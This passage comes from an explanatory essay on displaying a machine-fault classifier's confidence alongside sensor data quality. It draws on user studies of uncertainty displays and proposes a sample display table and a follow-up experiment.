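Even a correct hard confidence doesn't settle whether a repair is worth the cost. Without the pressure reading, the answer for the first pump is right 69% of the time. With it, the classifier would be right 95% of the time at normal pressure and 70% at low pressure, so its accuracy would be

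$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.85$$

The reading therefore prevents a wrong answer in 16% of such cases. If a wrong answer costs €10,000, the reading is worth up to €1,600. But if the two possible pressures were equally likely and gave probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the reading would change the answer half the time and improve accuracy by only one percentage point.

### One number or several

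Designers disagree about how much of this to display. They could combine the model's confidence and the quality of the data in one probability, or show the two separately.

A single probability is easy to use. A factory can decide in advance to stop a machine when the probability of a fault exceeds some limit, and nobody has to estimate how much a six-hour-old reading should lower a confidence of 0.96. The tag experiments support showing a single probability, because participants who were shown separate ratings took longer and mostly used the bad column anyway.

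People may also not read the details. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 283 participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. Most participants also failed an attention test hidden in an explanation. They were paid volunteers with little at stake, so engineers responsible for a machine might read more carefully.

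More detail can do harm. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them find its errors. Showing it for individual relations in the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. Some users may have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. *Wearing Trust* (2026), a study of older adults with health wearables, found that people thought a device was more capable if its display was dense and updated often, whether or not they understood the display. A row of sensor readings that changes every second could have the same effect in a factory.

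The argument for separate fields is that users can't tell the cause from one combined number. As with the flood cameras, a difficult case needs an expert and a faulty input needs repair, but a probability of 0.70 could mean either.

Clinicians seem to want to know why an AI system is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) presented clinicians with two situations in which an AI system for prescribing drugs was uncertain, one because of the case itself and the other because of a gap in the model's knowledge. About 60% said the two needed fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, while 23% would treat them the same way. When the uncertainty came from the case, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the AI to give no recommendation. When it came from a gap in knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation.

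This survey measured preferences, and clinicians who prefer separate explanations may not make better decisions with them. It also didn't include a faulty or outdated input. The evidence against separate fields is no more direct, because the students could not repair the commuting times and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* studied uncertainty in a model's output rather than the condition of its data.

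A reasonable compromise is to always show one tested probability and name a data problem only when there is one, so that users normally have little extra to read. Price and Shanks also suggest using tags selectively, where they are most likely to help. The message should include an action the user can take, as the better refusal messages on smartwatches do. A factory operator usually has more time to read such a message than a Tesla driver in fog.

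### A display for a machine-fault classifier

The table shows what such a display might contain at 14:10 for the pump, which has three sensors. All the numbers are invented. In the middle column, the vibration sensor lost its connection six hours ago and the system kept using its last reading. In the right-hand column, dirt has blocked the pressure sensor, and a flat-line check has detected the blockage.

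| | Good data | Stale feed | Blocked sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | worn bearing | worn bearing, as of 08:10 | withheld (most likely a worn bearing) |
| Model's confidence | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.69 without pressure |
| Vibration sensor | working, 2 seconds old | no connection, 6 hours old | working, 2 seconds old |
| Temperature sensor | working, 5 seconds old | working, 5 seconds old | working, 5 seconds old |
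| Pressure sensor | working, 3 seconds old | working, 3 seconds old | blocked, reading ignored |
| Accuracy on data like this | right 94 times out of 100 | right 71 times out of 100 | right 68 times out of 100 |
| Next step | replace the bearing at the next planned stop | reconnect the vibration sensor and run the classifier again | clean the pressure sensor and run the classifier again; 40% chance of a different answer |

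When the data is good, the operator needs only the answer, the accuracy and the next step. A small "all sensors working" message could replace the three sensor rows.

When the feed is stale, the model's confidence is still 0.96 because the model receives the old vibration reading without its age. The accuracy of 71 out of 100 comes from earlier cases with similarly old readings. Engineers can count these as they would the traffic-sign reader's errors in rain, but they need cases in which a mechanic opened the pump and found the real fault. If 100 such cases produced 71 right answers, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 62% to 80%, so splitting the cases into a separate group for every hour of age would make little sense.

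An operator who sees a confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 71 out of 100 might not know which to believe. The accuracy is the better guide, so it should be displayed in larger type, and the display could hide the model's confidence whenever an important reading is old. Engineers would still want to see the confidence in a detailed view, because they could tell from high confidence and low accuracy that the model isn't responding to the age of the data.

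When the sensor is blocked, the system treats the pressure as missing and recalculates the confidence. The 40% in the last row is 1 minus the hard confidence of 0.60. If the display showed only the accuracy, the operator would see 71 for the stale feed and 68 for the blocked sensor, and would not know that the feed needs reconnecting and the sensor needs cleaning.

Researchers have tested some parts of this display on users. Several experiments support showing the model's confidence, but their results differ on whether it improves the final decision. The skin-cancer experiment supports the "out of 100" wording, but used it for model uncertainty, not for accuracy on data of a certain quality. The closest evidence for the accuracy row comes from *Beyond Predictions*, in which an AI helper described its strengths and weaknesses. The students understood traffic-light tags but mostly did not act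 on them, and the surgical-data users found sensor status easy to read.

None of these experiments tested showing people the age of each reading beside an AI's answer, the chance that a missing reading would change the answer, or a next step for repairing the data. The whole seven-row display is also untested. Even if each part works alone, seven rows may be too many to read while an alarm is sounding.

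An experiment could compare this display with one that shows only the combined probability. Mechanics would see the same set of cases, including hard faults with good data and easy ones with a stale feed, and choose whether to act on the answer, call an expert or repair a sensor. If 50% chose the right action with one number and 65% with separate fields, the researchers would need about 170 mechanics in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is roughly ten times as many as in each group of the flat experiment.
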